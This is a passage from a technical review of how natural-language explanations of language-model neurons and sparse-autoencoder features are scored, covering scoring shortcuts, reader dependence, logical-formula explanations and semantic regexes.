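In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen measured how high a score can be reached without using the explanation. Chen took 500 random features of GPT-2 small from Neuronpedia, with 1,001 stored fuzzing runs. In each run, a language model had judged whether the marked tokens in each of 25 short passages fit the explanation. Of the 25 passages, 20 activate the feature.

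The results are given as balanced accuracy, which averages the share of activating passages judged correctly and the share of non-activating passages judged correctly. Guessing gives 0.5. The language models scored 0.838, and a rule that only counts the marks scored 0.969.

The rule works because of how the software places the marks. In an activating passage, it marks every token with at least 30 percent of the passage's highest activation. A non-activating passage has no activations, so the software marks a fixed number of random tokens. That number is the average count of tokens with any activation, however faint, in the activating passages, rounded up. If a feature responds strongly to "1987" and faintly to the next two words, the software will mark one token in that passage but three in each non-activating one. The actual averages were 1.9 marked tokens per activating passage and 3.6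 per non-activating passage.

The rule is to answer yes whenever a passage has a different number of marks from the non-activating passages. This gives the right answer for all the non-activating passages and about 94 percent of the activating ones, so the average of the two accuracies is 0.97.

This comparison favours the rule, because Chen supplied it with the number of marks on the non-activating passages. Another rule, which scored 0.905, doesn't need that number. It answers yes to any passage with fewer marks than the largest count in the run. Chen devised it after seeing the data, but it still scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. The result was inconclusive on a small set of 27 runs from a Gemma model.

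Chen found a different giveaway in OpenAI's data from 2023, which lists each neuron's five most strongly activating passages first. Chen predicted 1 for every token in those five passages and 0 for every other token. On 400 neurons in GPT-2 XL, this method scored 0.227 on average, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulator, and it scored higher than GPT-4 on 287 of them.

GPT-4 didn't have access to the file order, so it could not have exploited it. The comparison instead shows how much of a simulation score comes from knowing which passages activate the neuron, without locating a single token. Chen separates the two kinds of credit with an identity:

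$$\rho = r_w\sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat{\eta}^2)} + r_b\,\eta\,\hat{\eta}$$

Here $r_b$ is the correlation between the predicted and real average activations of passages, and $r_w$ is the correlation between the predicted and real deviations of individual tokens from those averages. $\eta^2$ is the share of the variation in real activations that lies between passages, and $\hat{\eta}^2$ is the same share for the predictions.

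An explanation can deserve its score on the second term. For example, "questions about the meaning of songs" should pick out the right passages even if it doesn't identify the right word in them. But readers need the first term to judge whether "days of the week" should have mentioned "on", or whether "specifically periods" excludes question marks, because those choices mostly affect which tokens within a passage should activate the neuron.

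### Do the language models use these cues?

A language model may not use a cue that is present in the test data. To test whether models were counting marks, Chen gave each non-activating passage the marks of an activating one, so that the number of marks carried no information. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499. Llama 3.1 70B, which had supplied many of the stored judgements, scored 0.861 before the change and 0.001 less after it, so it had evidently not been counting marks.

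Gemini 2.0 Flash, the other main scorer, may have used the position of the marks. Neuronpedia centres activating passages on the strongest activation, so their middle token is usually marked. Gemini was 24 percentage points less likely to accept an activating passage when its middle token was unmarked. Llama's acceptance rate fell by only 4 points on the same passages, which suggests that they were not just harder to judge. Google had retired this version of Gemini, so Chen could not retest it.

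For simulation, Chen built new passages from web text, each 64 tokens long, with the activation at a random position. For each of 49 features, half of the passages were random text. Chen then compared scores for the real explanations with scores for shuffled ones, which pair each feature with another feature's explanation.

| Reader | Real explanation | Shuffled explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 |
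| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 | 0.019 |

Jev is a commercial model that chooses among fixed answer options instead of writing text. Always predicting the same position in the passage scored at most 0.015. Chen's swap changed only the words of the explanation, so both models must have used those words.

Scores on the stored passages are harder to interpret. Chen trained a small model to predict activations on them, and it scored 0.526 with the explanations and 0.438 when trained without any. An explanation could therefore contribute nothing even if the score on those passages is 0.4.

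None of this shows that published rankings of features are wrong. Jev ranked the 49 features in a fairly similar order on the stored and new passages (rank correlation 0.73), and a test that Chen specified in advance didn't find that the position cue reordered them. The test may not be very sensitive. When Chen planted a cue in half of the features, the test missed it in all 200 trials, but the planted cue hardly changed the order, so there may have been little to find.

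### One explanation, several readers

Chen tested how much an explanation's score depends on its reader by giving different readers GPT-4's explanations of the 400 neurons, with the same passages each time.

| Reader | Average score |
|---|---|
| Jev | 0.197 |
| GPT-4 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, whole passage at once | 0.125 |
| Qwen3 8B, one token at a time | 0.072 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, one token at a time | 0.068 |

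GPT-4 predicted each activation from the text up to that token, while Jev could also use the text after it. This seems to explain little of the difference in their scores, because on 100 of the neurons Jev's score fell only from 0.185 to 0.182 when Chen hid the later text. Jev's training data, which its developer hasn't disclosed, could also include OpenAI's published activations.

The two Llama results are more striking because the model and the explanations were the same in both. Asking about one token at a time, on a ten-level scale, roughly halved the score. "The reader" therefore has to mean the model together with its instructions.

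Which reader does better depends on the measure. Jev beat GPT-4 on 256 of the 400 neurons by ordinary correlation, and most of its lead came from picking out the right passages. GPT-4 was slightly ahead by rank correlation, which ignores the size of the predictions, but the difference (0.083 to Jev's 0.074) could be due to chance.

These averages don't show why the readers differ. The explanation's wording would be at fault if two readers took "related food items" to cover different foods, but not if they agreed about the foods and differed in how reliably they spotted them in a passage.

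### Same words, different test text

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben and colleagues tested features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They kept the scoring model fixed (Google's Gemini Flash) and varied the source of the text, the random draw of passages, the explainer and the wording. For comparison, they also varied the design of the sparse autoencoder, which researchers often use these scores to evaluate.

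The procedure affected scores more than the autoencoder did on every measure. In the paper's detailed breakdown for simulation on Pythia-160M, which passages were drawn accounts for 50 percent of the variation in scores, and the autoencoder's design accounts for 2 percent. The main text puts the passages' share at 59 percent.

One feature received almost the same explanation in all five draws. Three of the five were identical, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", but their simulation scores were 0.251, 0.729 and −0.008, so the wording can't have caused those differences.

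Luck in choosing passages may not be the whole cause either. On Pythia-160M, the average simulation score of all the features ranged from −0.12 in one draw to 0.52 in another, though an average over more than 200 features should barely change between random draws. The five draws also ranked in the same order for both language models. Both patterns suggest that something else differed systematically between the draws, so the 50 percent probably overstates the effect of chance.

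Changing the source of the text can produce a different explanation that also scores well. For one feature, the explainer wrote about bacteria and infection when its passages came from a general collection, and about computer viruses when they came from code. The simulation scores were 0.874 and 0.793 respectively, with each explanation tested on text from the same source as its passages. Someone who saw only the first explanation and its score would have no reason to expect the feature to respond to computer viruses.

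The experiment closest to a test of wording used paraphrases. Gemini Flash rewrote each explanation three times with instructions to keep exactly the same meaning, and then scored all four versions on the same passages. Van der Ben and colleagues measured stability with the intraclass correlation:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

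The numerator is the variation between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variation among the four versions of one feature's explanation. The result is close to 1 if rewording hardly affects a feature's score.

| Measure | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Detection | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Fuzzing | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Simulation and detection scores are therefore fairly robust to rewording. Gemini Flash might be unusually good at matching its own paraphrases, but paraphrases by GPT-4o-mini gave similar results on Pythia-160M, with 0.80 for simulation and 0.87 for detection.

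Van der Ben and colleagues conclude from the low figures for fuzzing that it responds to surface wording rather than meaning. But the scorer may have been close to guessing, since average fuzzing scores in this experiment were between 0.51 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. In that case, scores would hardly differ between features, and the ICC would be low whatever the wording.

### Explanations of untrained networks

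A good score also doesn't show that a network has learned the concept in the explanation. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary Pythia models and on copies with random weights. They had Llama 3.1 70B explain 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the explanations by fuzzing.

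In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, features of the random copies scored about as well as those of the trained network. The gap was wider in small models. Scores fell almost to chance only in a control where each word received new random numbers every time it appeared.

The random networks could score well because they still turn the same word into similar numbers each time, and a feature can pick that up. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. Features in random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. They claim that average scores can fail to reveal interesting features in trained networks, not that trained networks lack them.

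Some of the explanations repeat the confusion between letters and meanings. One feature of an untrained model was most active on "trainers", whether the passage was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. Llama's explanation began with "Nouns denoting people who train others". Another feature responded to "Stark" in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark", and Llama described it as responding to nouns for people or things with authority over something. A network with random weights has not learned what a trainer is, so "the word 'trainers'" would have been a better explanation. But if the test contained few other words for instructors, the wrong explanation would score almost as well.

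### What a score has to beat

Chen proposes two conditions for treating a score as evidence about an explanation. The score must be higher than that of the best rule that ignores the explanation, and a shuffled explanation must not beat that rule. If $G$ is the score of the best such rule, $E$ is the real explanation and $E'$ is the shuffled one, then

$$\text{score}(E) > G \geq \text{score}(E').$$

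The first condition can fail even when the explanation clearly helps. On the 400 neurons, Jev scored 0.197 with the real explanations and 0.017 with shuffled ones, so the words made a difference, but 0.197 is still below the 0.227 available from the file order.

A score that meets both conditions would still be weak evidence for the exact wording, because a shuffled explanation is usually about an unrelated subject. For the pizza neuron, the single word "food" would probably score much higher than a shuffled explanation such as "algebraic equations". To support the wording "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", a score should also be higher than those of "periods" and "sentence-ending punctuation", with the same reader and passages. Those passages need to include plenty of question marks, or the reader will make nearly the same predictions from all three explanations.

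Rival explanations can be hard to tell apart by score. In Chen's data, Jev scored all 105 explanations that Neuronpedia had for the 49 features, most of which had two. When Chen split each feature's passages into two halves, the best-scoring explanation differed between the halves for 25 to 31 percent of features. Ten passages per feature were too few to choose between explanations, and two wordings of one idea will often differ in score by less than two rival explanations do.

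### Could a test isolate vagueness?

None of these experiments separates vagueness from other causes of error. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a feature is hard to interpret. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* shows eight features with explanation scores of 0.6 or less, and most of them look easy to interpret. New text written to match their activating examples activated them at least 80 percent of the time.

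The paraphrase test keeps the reader and the passages fixed, but the paraphrase also keeps any vagueness in the original. "References to pizza and similar foods" is a fair paraphrase of "mentions of pizza and related food items", and neither makes clear whether flour counts. A reader that treats them alike will give them the same score. Comparing scores from different readers could reveal that they interpret a phrase differently, but the scores could also differ because some readers are more skilled.

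Oikarinen and colleagues also test measures by removing correct inputs from a concept's list, which makes the concept too narrow. Like their test with extra inputs, this changes the list directly, so no reader has to interpret a sentence. The two tests show whether a measure can detect an explanation that is too broad or too narrow, but they don't cover vagueness, because a list has no borderline cases.

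A test of vagueness could compare how much readers agree before and after someone makes an explanation's wording more precise. Suppose two models judge whether an explanation covers each of 40 foods, half of them clear cases and half borderline.

| Explanation | Agreement on clear cases | Agreement on borderline cases |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza and related food items | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Pizza and anything used to make it, including flour | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

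The readers and foods are the same in both rows, so we can attribute the seven extra agreements to the wording. Agreement on the clear cases suggests that the models understood the task. The comparison doesn't use the neuron's activations, so a polysemantic neuron or a mistaken explainer can't affect the result. We could then use the activations separately to check whether the more precise explanation is also true of the neuron.

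An explanation could still be somewhat vague even if its readers agree on what it covers. Two models trained on similar text might both exclude flour from "related food items", even though the phrase doesn't require it. Including people, or models from different developers, among the readers could help reveal such cases.

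## Logical formulas over labelled concepts

The main attraction of English is that readers don't have to learn it. A stricter English would lose this advantage if readers had to learn its rules, which is why Huang and colleagues suggest using an existing formal language instead, such as a programming language. (Researchers have since tried this with Python programs that reproduce attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between tokens.)

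This argument doesn't settle how much training each option would take, but Boggust and colleagues' study of 24 AI experts gives some evidence. Someone who had never seen the rules of a stricter English would still get the general idea of "periods only". But they might not realise there were rules to learn, whereas an unfamiliar notation makes this obvious.

In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) also favour a formal language, which they define as a fixed vocabulary of symbols and a mechanism that gives each symbol a meaning. For example, a person might judge an object to be round to degree 0.9 and small to degree 0.3. If "and" means multiplication, the object is small and round to degree 0.27.

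They add three requirements. The person and the model must agree on what each concept means, the model's output must depend only on those concepts, and the expressions must be simple enough for the person to reason about. A rule with a thousand conditions could have an exact meaning, but nobody could make sense of it. An early attempt to explain neurons with formulas had difficulty both with agreeing on meanings and with keeping expressions simple.

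### Searching for a formula

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) explains neurons with formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", built from concepts that people had labelled in a dataset. An older method, Network Dissection, gave each neuron only the single concept that fitted it best.

Their main experiment used the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network that classifies photographs by type of scene. Each neuron outputs a number, its activation, for each region of a picture. Mu and Andreas counted a neuron as firing on the 0.5 percent of pixels with the highest activations. People had marked which pixels in the photographs show each of 1,105 scenes, objects, parts and colours, so any formula is true or false of each pixel.

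The score for a formula is its intersection over union, or IoU. If $N$ is the set of pixels on which the neuron fires and $F$ is the set of pixels of which the formula is true, then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|N \cap F|}{|N \cup F|}.$$

The IoU is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate its advantage with a neuron that fires only on dogs and cats. "Dog" has perfect precision and "animal" has perfect recall, but only "pet" has an IoU of 1. F1 also balances precision and recall, and it always ranks explanations of a neuron in the same order as IoU, because $\text{IoU} = F_1/(2-F_1)$.

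With 1,105 concepts and three ways to join them (AND, OR and AND NOT), there are about 12 billion ways to build a formula from three concepts. Mu and Andreas therefore used beam search, which explores only the most promising ones:

1. Compute the IoU of every single concept and keep the ten best.
2. Join each formula kept so far to every concept in each possible way, and compute the IoU of the results.
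3. Keep the ten best results and repeat step 2 until the formulas reach the maximum length.

As an invented example, suppose a neuron fires on 40 pixels: 24 of the 30 that show non-blue water, 2 of the 20 that show blue water, 8 of the 10 that show a non-blue river, and 6 that show other things that aren't blue. It doesn't fire on any of the 10 pixels of blue river or the 40 pixels of blue sky.

| Formula | Pixels it covers | Of these, neuron fires on | IoU |
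|---|---|---|---|
| water | 50 | 26 | 0.41 |
| river | 20 | 8 | 0.15 |
| blue | 70 | 2 | 0.02 |
| water OR river | 70 | 34 | 0.45 |
| water AND NOT blue | 30 | 24 | 0.52 |
| (water AND NOT blue) OR river | 50 | 32 | 0.55 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 40 | 32 | 0.67 |

A search that kept only one formula at each step would go from "water" to "water AND NOT blue" and finish with an IoU of 0.55. It would miss the formula that scores 0.67 because it would already have discarded "water OR river". Keeping two formulas at each step is enough to find it here, but in a larger problem, even a search that keeps ten could miss the best formula.

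La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed a search that always finds the best formula up to a chosen length. It calculates the highest IoU that each partial formula could still reach, and drops those that can't beat the best result so far. In three image networks, beam search had missed the optimal formula for 9, 23 and 39 percent of neurons. The difference in IoU was usually small. In the ResNet, the affected neurons had an average IoU of 0.073 with beam search and 0.077 with the optimal formulas.

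Some pairs of formulas used the same concepts but grouped them differently. For one neuron, "(table OR sink) AND white" scored 0.036 and "(white AND table) OR sink" scored 0.040. The English phrase "white tables or sinks" could mean either formula, but the brackets show whether the sinks have to be white.

### Results for images and sentences

Longer formulas fitted the image neurons better. In Mu and Andreas's experiment, the average IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts, with little improvement after that. One neuron's best single concept was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Its ten-concept formula scored 0.17 and covered pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields but not football fields, so the neuron seems to respond to sports fields in general.

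An IoU of 0.099 is low, equivalent to an F1 of 0.18. But that F1 isn't comparable with the 0.56 from the 2023 audit of GPT-4's explanations, because a pixel test is stricter in some ways. For example, if a neuron fires only on horses' heads and the label covers the whole animal, "horse" will score badly even though it is a fairly good description.

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 of the neurons by hand. They judged that 69 percent responded to a meaningful combination of concepts and 31 percent to at least some unrelated ones. Even the meaningful formulas were sometimes hard to understand. Judging by the pictures, one neuron seems to detect vertical rails, but the dataset has no label for these, and the neuron's formula, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", looks like a random list. The formula alone did not explain the neuron well enough, because the researchers had to look at the pictures and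 describe the pattern in English.

They also studied a network for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The concepts were mostly simple facts about 10,000 pairs of sentences, such as whether the second sentence contains a particular common word. One neuron's formula required "nobody" in the second sentence, plus some minor conditions, and had an IoU of 0.465.

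That formula helped the researchers predict a mistake by the network. The first sentence of a pair described three women preparing a meal, and the researchers changed the second from "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking". The network then classified the pair as a contradiction, which it isn't.

Other formulas were less helpful. The formula for unit 473 required a noun in the first sentence and excluded "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" from the second. Its IoU was 0.586, the highest of the four examples printed together, but Mu and Andreas labelled the neuron "unclear" and counted it among those their concepts did not explain well. Most sentences contain a noun, so the formula is probably true of most pairs. A formula true of every pair would have an IoU equal to the share of pairs on which the neuron fires. The high score may therefore reflect little more than how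 often this neuron fires.

### Length and readability

In the language experiment, scores were still rising when formulas had more than 30 concepts. Increasing the maximum length gives the search more formulas to choose from, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean a better understanding of the neuron. With enough conditions, a formula could list the exceptions one by one. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* warns that length can inflate IoU, and limits formulas to three concepts, as much of the later work does.

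A limit of three concepts keeps formulas readable but can leave out much of what a neuron responds to. The three-concept formula for the sports-field neuron had an IoU of only 0.12. Features of language models may need far longer descriptions. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) uses rules such as "[Canadian city] ... speaks → English", meaning that "English" becomes more likely after "speaks" if a Canadian city appears earlier in the text. Most features needed around 100 rules for a good description.

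Each of those rules is easy to read, but few people could keep 100 of them in mind and predict what the feature will do. The phrase "languages spoken in particular places" would be a much more convenient summary of rules like the one about Canadian cities, but it wouldn't specify which places count. A practical compromise would be to give readers the short English phrase and use the rules for testing.

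### "Specifically periods" as a formula

A formula can separate two of the readings of "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". The narrow reading becomes "period", and the wide reading becomes "period OR question mark OR exclamation mark".

In the invented test set of punctuation marks, one neuron fired on all 60 periods and on 5 of the 40 other sentence-ending marks. For this neuron, "period" has an IoU of $60/65 \approx 0.92$ and the longer formula 0.65. For the neuron that fired on all 100 marks, "period" has an IoU of 0.60 and the longer formula 1.00. A search would give the two neurons different formulas, but the English phrase could describe either neuron.

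Neither formula expresses the graded reading, on which the neuron responds to all the marks but most strongly to periods. A formula is either true or false, and the test treats all activations above the threshold alike. Clustered Compositional Explanations, the method from the 2023 paper, partly solves this problem by dividing each neuron's activations into five ranges and finding a formula for each. The graded reading could then be expressed as "period" for the highest range and "question mark OR exclamation mark" for a lower one.

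The researchers found a similar pattern in image networks, where a neuron's lower activations often corresponded to general things, such as buildings or sky, and its higher activations to more specific objects. One neuron responded to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose.

The lowest ranges were much less informative. In ResNet-18, 93 percent of the formulas for the lowest range were generic, such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey", and the search also produced these for untrained networks. Such formulas cover so much of each picture that they overlap with almost any widespread activation. The average IoU was 0.27 in the lowest range and 0.09 in the highest. The overall average of 0.15, compared with 0.08 for Mu and Andreas's method, therefore overstates how good the new formulas are.

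### Who decides what a label means

A formula defines exactly how concepts are combined, but the meaning of each concept depends on how annotators labelled the data. For example, "period" includes the dots in "Dr." and "3.14" only if annotators labelled those dots as periods, which anyone with the dataset can check. Similarly, if annotators had labelled foods as "related to pizza", we could check whether they included flour.

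Someone who has only the formula can still misunderstand it. In ordinary English, "water OR river" is redundant because a river is water, but it makes sense if the annotators labelled some rivers only as "river". The labels also limit what a formula can describe, as in the vertical rails example.

La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, let users choose the concepts. A segmentation model then labels the pixels instead of human annotators, by finding the parts of a picture that match a given word. One neuron seemed to respond to shop windows, but the original list had no such concept and the search returned "trade name". When the researchers added the missing concepts, the new formula included them and had a higher IoU.

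The segmentation model doesn't always label pictures as people do. When both used the same list of concepts, the explanations for the highest activations shared only 56 percent of their labels. One neuron was a "cdplayer" detector according to the human labels and a "videoplayer" detector according to the model's. The difference would matter to someone who took the formula as an exact prediction, but it may not matter much to someone browsing, since 100 participants gave both sets of explanations an average of 3.53 out of 5 for how well they matched the highlighted parts of the pictures.

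Features can fit a concept poorly even when its labels are indisputable. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, used the first letters of tokens as concepts. In each of 36 sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, they took the features that fired on at least 70 percent of the tokens beginning with a given letter and found the most selective one. Only 5 percent of the features found this way closely matched their letter.

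The feature for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". A formal rule for it scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 over the model's whole vocabulary was only 0.55. Whether a token begins with "b" is clear, so vague labels can't explain the poor fit. The feature responds to something close to the human concept, but not identical.

### What NOT means

NOT has an exact logical meaning but is easy to misread. The formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" could suggest that blue suppresses the neuron. It means only that the neuron's activations overlap better with water and rivers once we exclude the blue pixels.

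Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, tested the stronger interpretation. They took the 100 pictures that activated each neuron most and pasted in a patch showing the concept that the neuron's formula excluded. In one network, VGG19, the average activation was 2.51 with these patches and 2.53 with random ones, so the excluded concepts had almost no effect of their own. Patches chosen because they activated a neuron least reduced the average activation from 2.98 to 0.94 across all the neurons tested, which shows that the neurons could be suppressed but that the formulas did not identify what suppressed them.

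An excluded concept can still matter in a particular case. Mu and Andreas found that a neuron for non-blue water contributed to the classification "swimming hole". When they made the water in a picture blue, the prediction of several networks changed to "grotto". But they selected this example by hand, so the average result from Hesse and colleagues is better evidence about NOT in general.

A formula can also make a prediction that nobody has tested. In La Rosa and Gilpin's work on optimal formulas, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room" for one neuron. The formula "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit" gets the same score, because no picture in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room. The two formulas make opposite predictions about such a picture, so testing which is right would require a new one.

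## Semantic regexes, a structured language for features

Mu and Andreas could build formulas only from concepts that people had already labelled. In October 2025, Boggust and colleagues introduced semantic regexes, which avoid this limit by allowing any English word or phrase as a concept inside a formal structure. They designed the language for features from sparse autoencoders, though it could describe neurons too.

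The name comes from regular expressions, or regexes, which programmers use to search text for patterns. The regex `colou?r` finds both "color" and "colour", because the question mark makes the "u" optional. An ordinary regex can't search for colours in general, since "red" and "blue" share no pattern of letters.

### The parts of the language

Boggust and colleagues looked through thousands of features on Neuronpedia by hand. They added a part to the language when a pattern kept recurring, and stopped once they could describe every feature they had examined. Three basic parts match pieces of text:

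- A symbol matches an exact string. `[:symbol color:]` matches "color" in "a splash of color".
- A lexeme matches any form of a word. `[:lexeme color:]` matches "colors" and "coloring".
- A field matches a category of meaning. `[:field color:]` matches "red" and "blue".

Four operators restrict or combine them:

- Context limits a pattern to a subject. `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` matches "a blue state" but not "blue skies".
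- Sequence puts one pattern directly after another. `[:lexeme color:][:field color:]` matches "colored yellow".
- A vertical bar separates alternatives. `[:field color:]([:symbol and:]|[:symbol or:])[:field color:]` matches "green or yellow" and "black and white".
- A question mark makes a part optional. `[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]` matches "a red rose" and "a daisy".

In their conference slides, Boggust and colleagues show a feature that activates on phrases such as "covered the story" and "covering the famine". Its English explanation mentions verbs that "denote the act of covering or reporting events or issues", so a reader would expect "reported" to activate the feature too. The semantic regex is `@{:context journalism:}[:lexeme cover:]`, which matches only forms of "cover".

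The explainer has to choose between a symbol, a lexeme and a field, which makes clear whether an explanation is about a word or its meaning. The label "forever" could refer to either, but `[:symbol forever:]` refers only to the word, while `[:field eternity:]` covers the idea.

### Translating "periods" and "pizza"

"Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" can be translated into a semantic regex in two ways. The narrow reading is `[:symbol .:]` and the wide reading is `[:symbol .:]|[:symbol ?:]|[:symbol !:]`. The writer must choose one, so it is clear whether question marks are included. The graded reading has no translation, as was also true with Mu and Andreas's formulas.

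The dots in "Dr." and "3.14" exactly match `[:symbol .:]`, so the expression makes a clear prediction about them, though it may be wrong. Excluding them would be hard because the language has no equivalent of NOT. We could try `@{:context end of a sentence:}([:symbol .:])`, but the instructions to the explainer reserve context for the topic of a passage, such as coding.

The English explanation "Mentions of pizza and related food items" could become the semantic regex `[:lexeme pizza:]|[:field pizza ingredient:]` or `[:lexeme pizza:]|[:field Italian dish:]`. Both specify how the related items are connected to pizza, but flour is still a borderline pizza ingredient. Because the explainer is instructed to use the fewest components that describe the pattern, there is also a real risk that it will write `[:field pizza:]`, which is about as vague as the English.

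Sequences can introduce an ambiguity that the English description didn't have. Boggust and colleagues translate "the last name of a politician when it follows their title" as `[:field political title:][:field last name:]`. The English description specifies that the feature activates on the name, but the expression matches the title and the name together.

The same thing happens if we add the missing condition to "days of the week". `[:symbol on:][:field day of the week:]` correctly requires "on", but it doesn't show whether the neuron fires on "on", on "Tuesday" or on both. If the neuron fires only on the day, a simulator that predicts both words has a precision of 0.50. Many ordinary regex systems avoid this with a "lookbehind", which requires certain text before the match without including that text in the match. Semantic regexes could adopt something similar.

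### Accuracy against two English methods

Boggust and colleagues compared semantic regexes with two kinds of English explanation. They tested 100 features per layer from three sets of sparse autoencoders, one for GPT-2 small and two for Gemma-2-2B, and used GPT-4o-mini to write and judge all the explanations. One English method, token-act-pair, follows OpenAI's 2023 procedure. The other, max-acts, follows Paulo and colleagues and marks the activating words within normal text.

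The researchers used detection, fuzzing and four other measures. Clarity compares the feature's response to text written from the explanation with its response to random text. For responsiveness and purity, the judge rates how clearly existing texts express the explanation. Responsiveness measures how well these ratings follow the activations, and purity measures how well the ratings separate activating text from random text. Faithfulness measures whether the explanation fits what the model writes when the researchers amplify the feature. The averages for GPT-2 follow.

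| Measure | token-act-pair | max-acts | Semantic regexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Detection | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Fuzzing | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Responsiveness | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Purity | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Faithfulness | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.37 |

Boggust and colleagues describe semantic regexes as on par with English. They tested statistically whether semantic regexes fell short by less than 5 percent, and found this in 5 of the 18 comparisons: clarity in all three sets, detection on GPT-2, and responsiveness on the larger Gemma set. Semantic regexes also did significantly better than token-act-pair on clarity in all three sets, and on detection, fuzzing and responsiveness in two.

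"On par" is fair if it means semantic regexes usually fall between the two English methods. But max-acts averaged higher than semantic regexes in 17 of the 18 comparisons, and semantic regexes had the lowest purity of the three methods in every set, including 0.58 on the smaller Gemma set, compared with 0.77 for max-acts.

Some of this gap could come from the judge's unfamiliarity with the notation, which it learned from a short description and a few examples. A more capable model, GPT-4o, raised the purity of semantic regexes from 0.68 to 0.74 on a sample of 520 features, but it also raised the purity of max-acts from 0.81 to 0.86, so the gap hardly changed. Both models are now old, and a current one might handle the notation better.

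The methods compared also differed in more than their language. The explainer saw ten passages when it wrote a semantic regex, 20 for max-acts and five for token-act-pair. It also wrote a short English explanation before each semantic regex, which helped it follow the syntax. A cleaner test would give the explainer one set of passages, then score both its English explanation and its translation of that explanation into a semantic regex.

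These measures would do little to reward greater precision anyway. The non-activating passages came from unrelated features, so they probably contained few close cases. For responsiveness, purity and faithfulness, the judge could rate a concept as "vaguely or partially expressed", but the researchers discarded those ratings before computing the score. A vague explanation therefore isn't penalized for its borderline cases, and similar scores don't show that the two kinds of explanation are equally vague.

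### Length and consistency

Semantic regexes had a median length of 41 characters, compared with 55 for token-act-pair and 139 for max-acts. For example, max-acts described one feature as responding to the sequence 54 "indicating a year, time, or numeric reference frequently associated with events", while the semantic regex was `[:symbol 54:]`. Token-act-pair descriptions are also in English but are much closer in length to semantic regexes than to max-acts descriptions, so most of the extra length in max-acts must come from its instructions and examples rather than from English itself.

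To measure consistency, Boggust and colleagues had each method describe the same feature five times from different random samples of activating text. Semantic regexes were identical 33.6 percent of the time, token-act-pair explanations 12.2 percent of the time, and max-acts explanations never.

Short descriptions are more likely to match by chance, and different wordings can mean the same thing, so these figures partly reflect length. Semantic regexes can also be written differently and mean the same thing. The paper's example is `@{:context Germany:}([:symbol German:])`, where the context adds almost nothing to the word "German".

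Identical descriptions make it easier to find features that have the same function. Two features in different layers of Gemma both activate on the token "Advertisement". Their English explanations were "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers", while both semantic regexes were `[:symbol Advertisement:]`. But a shared description can hide differences, as with McCann's features labelled "plural nouns", so matching expressions are a reason to compare two features but don't prove that they are redundant.

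### The study of 24 AI experts

Boggust and colleagues gave each of 24 AI experts three max-acts explanations and three semantic regexes, all for different features, and collected four phrases for each description.

The researchers ran the phrases through GPT-2 and recorded the activations. If $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the phrases that should activate the feature and $c$ is the one that should not, the participant's score is

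$$\max\big(a(p_1), a(p_2), a(p_3)\big) - a(c).$$

A high score means the participant knew roughly where the feature's boundary lies. A score near zero could mean that none of the phrases activated the feature or that all of them did.

Participants scored at least as high with semantic regexes as with English descriptions on 9 of the 12 features. The participant who misjudged "expected to" and the one who took "p.m." to mean any time in the evening had both read English descriptions. The semantic regex `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]` contains no extra remark that a reader could misinterpret, and everyone who read `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` included "p.m." in their activating phrases.

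One of the two features on which English did better activates on days of the week, but only slightly when the day stands alone. Its semantic regex was `[:field days of the week:]`, and many participants reasonably wrote just "Monday". The English version, "days of the week indicating specific events", prompted them to write longer phrases, which activated the feature more strongly. The extra words gave participants a hint about the surrounding text, even though they don't state the condition accurately.

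The result on 9 of 12 features is suggestive at most. Each description had about six readers on average. If the two formats were equally good and never tied, semantic regexes would still win on at least nine features about 7 percent of the time. Boggust and colleagues also count ties in favour of semantic regexes, which makes such a result more likely by chance. They meant the study to give qualitative insight, and the individual misreadings are more informative than the total.

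### Do readers need training?

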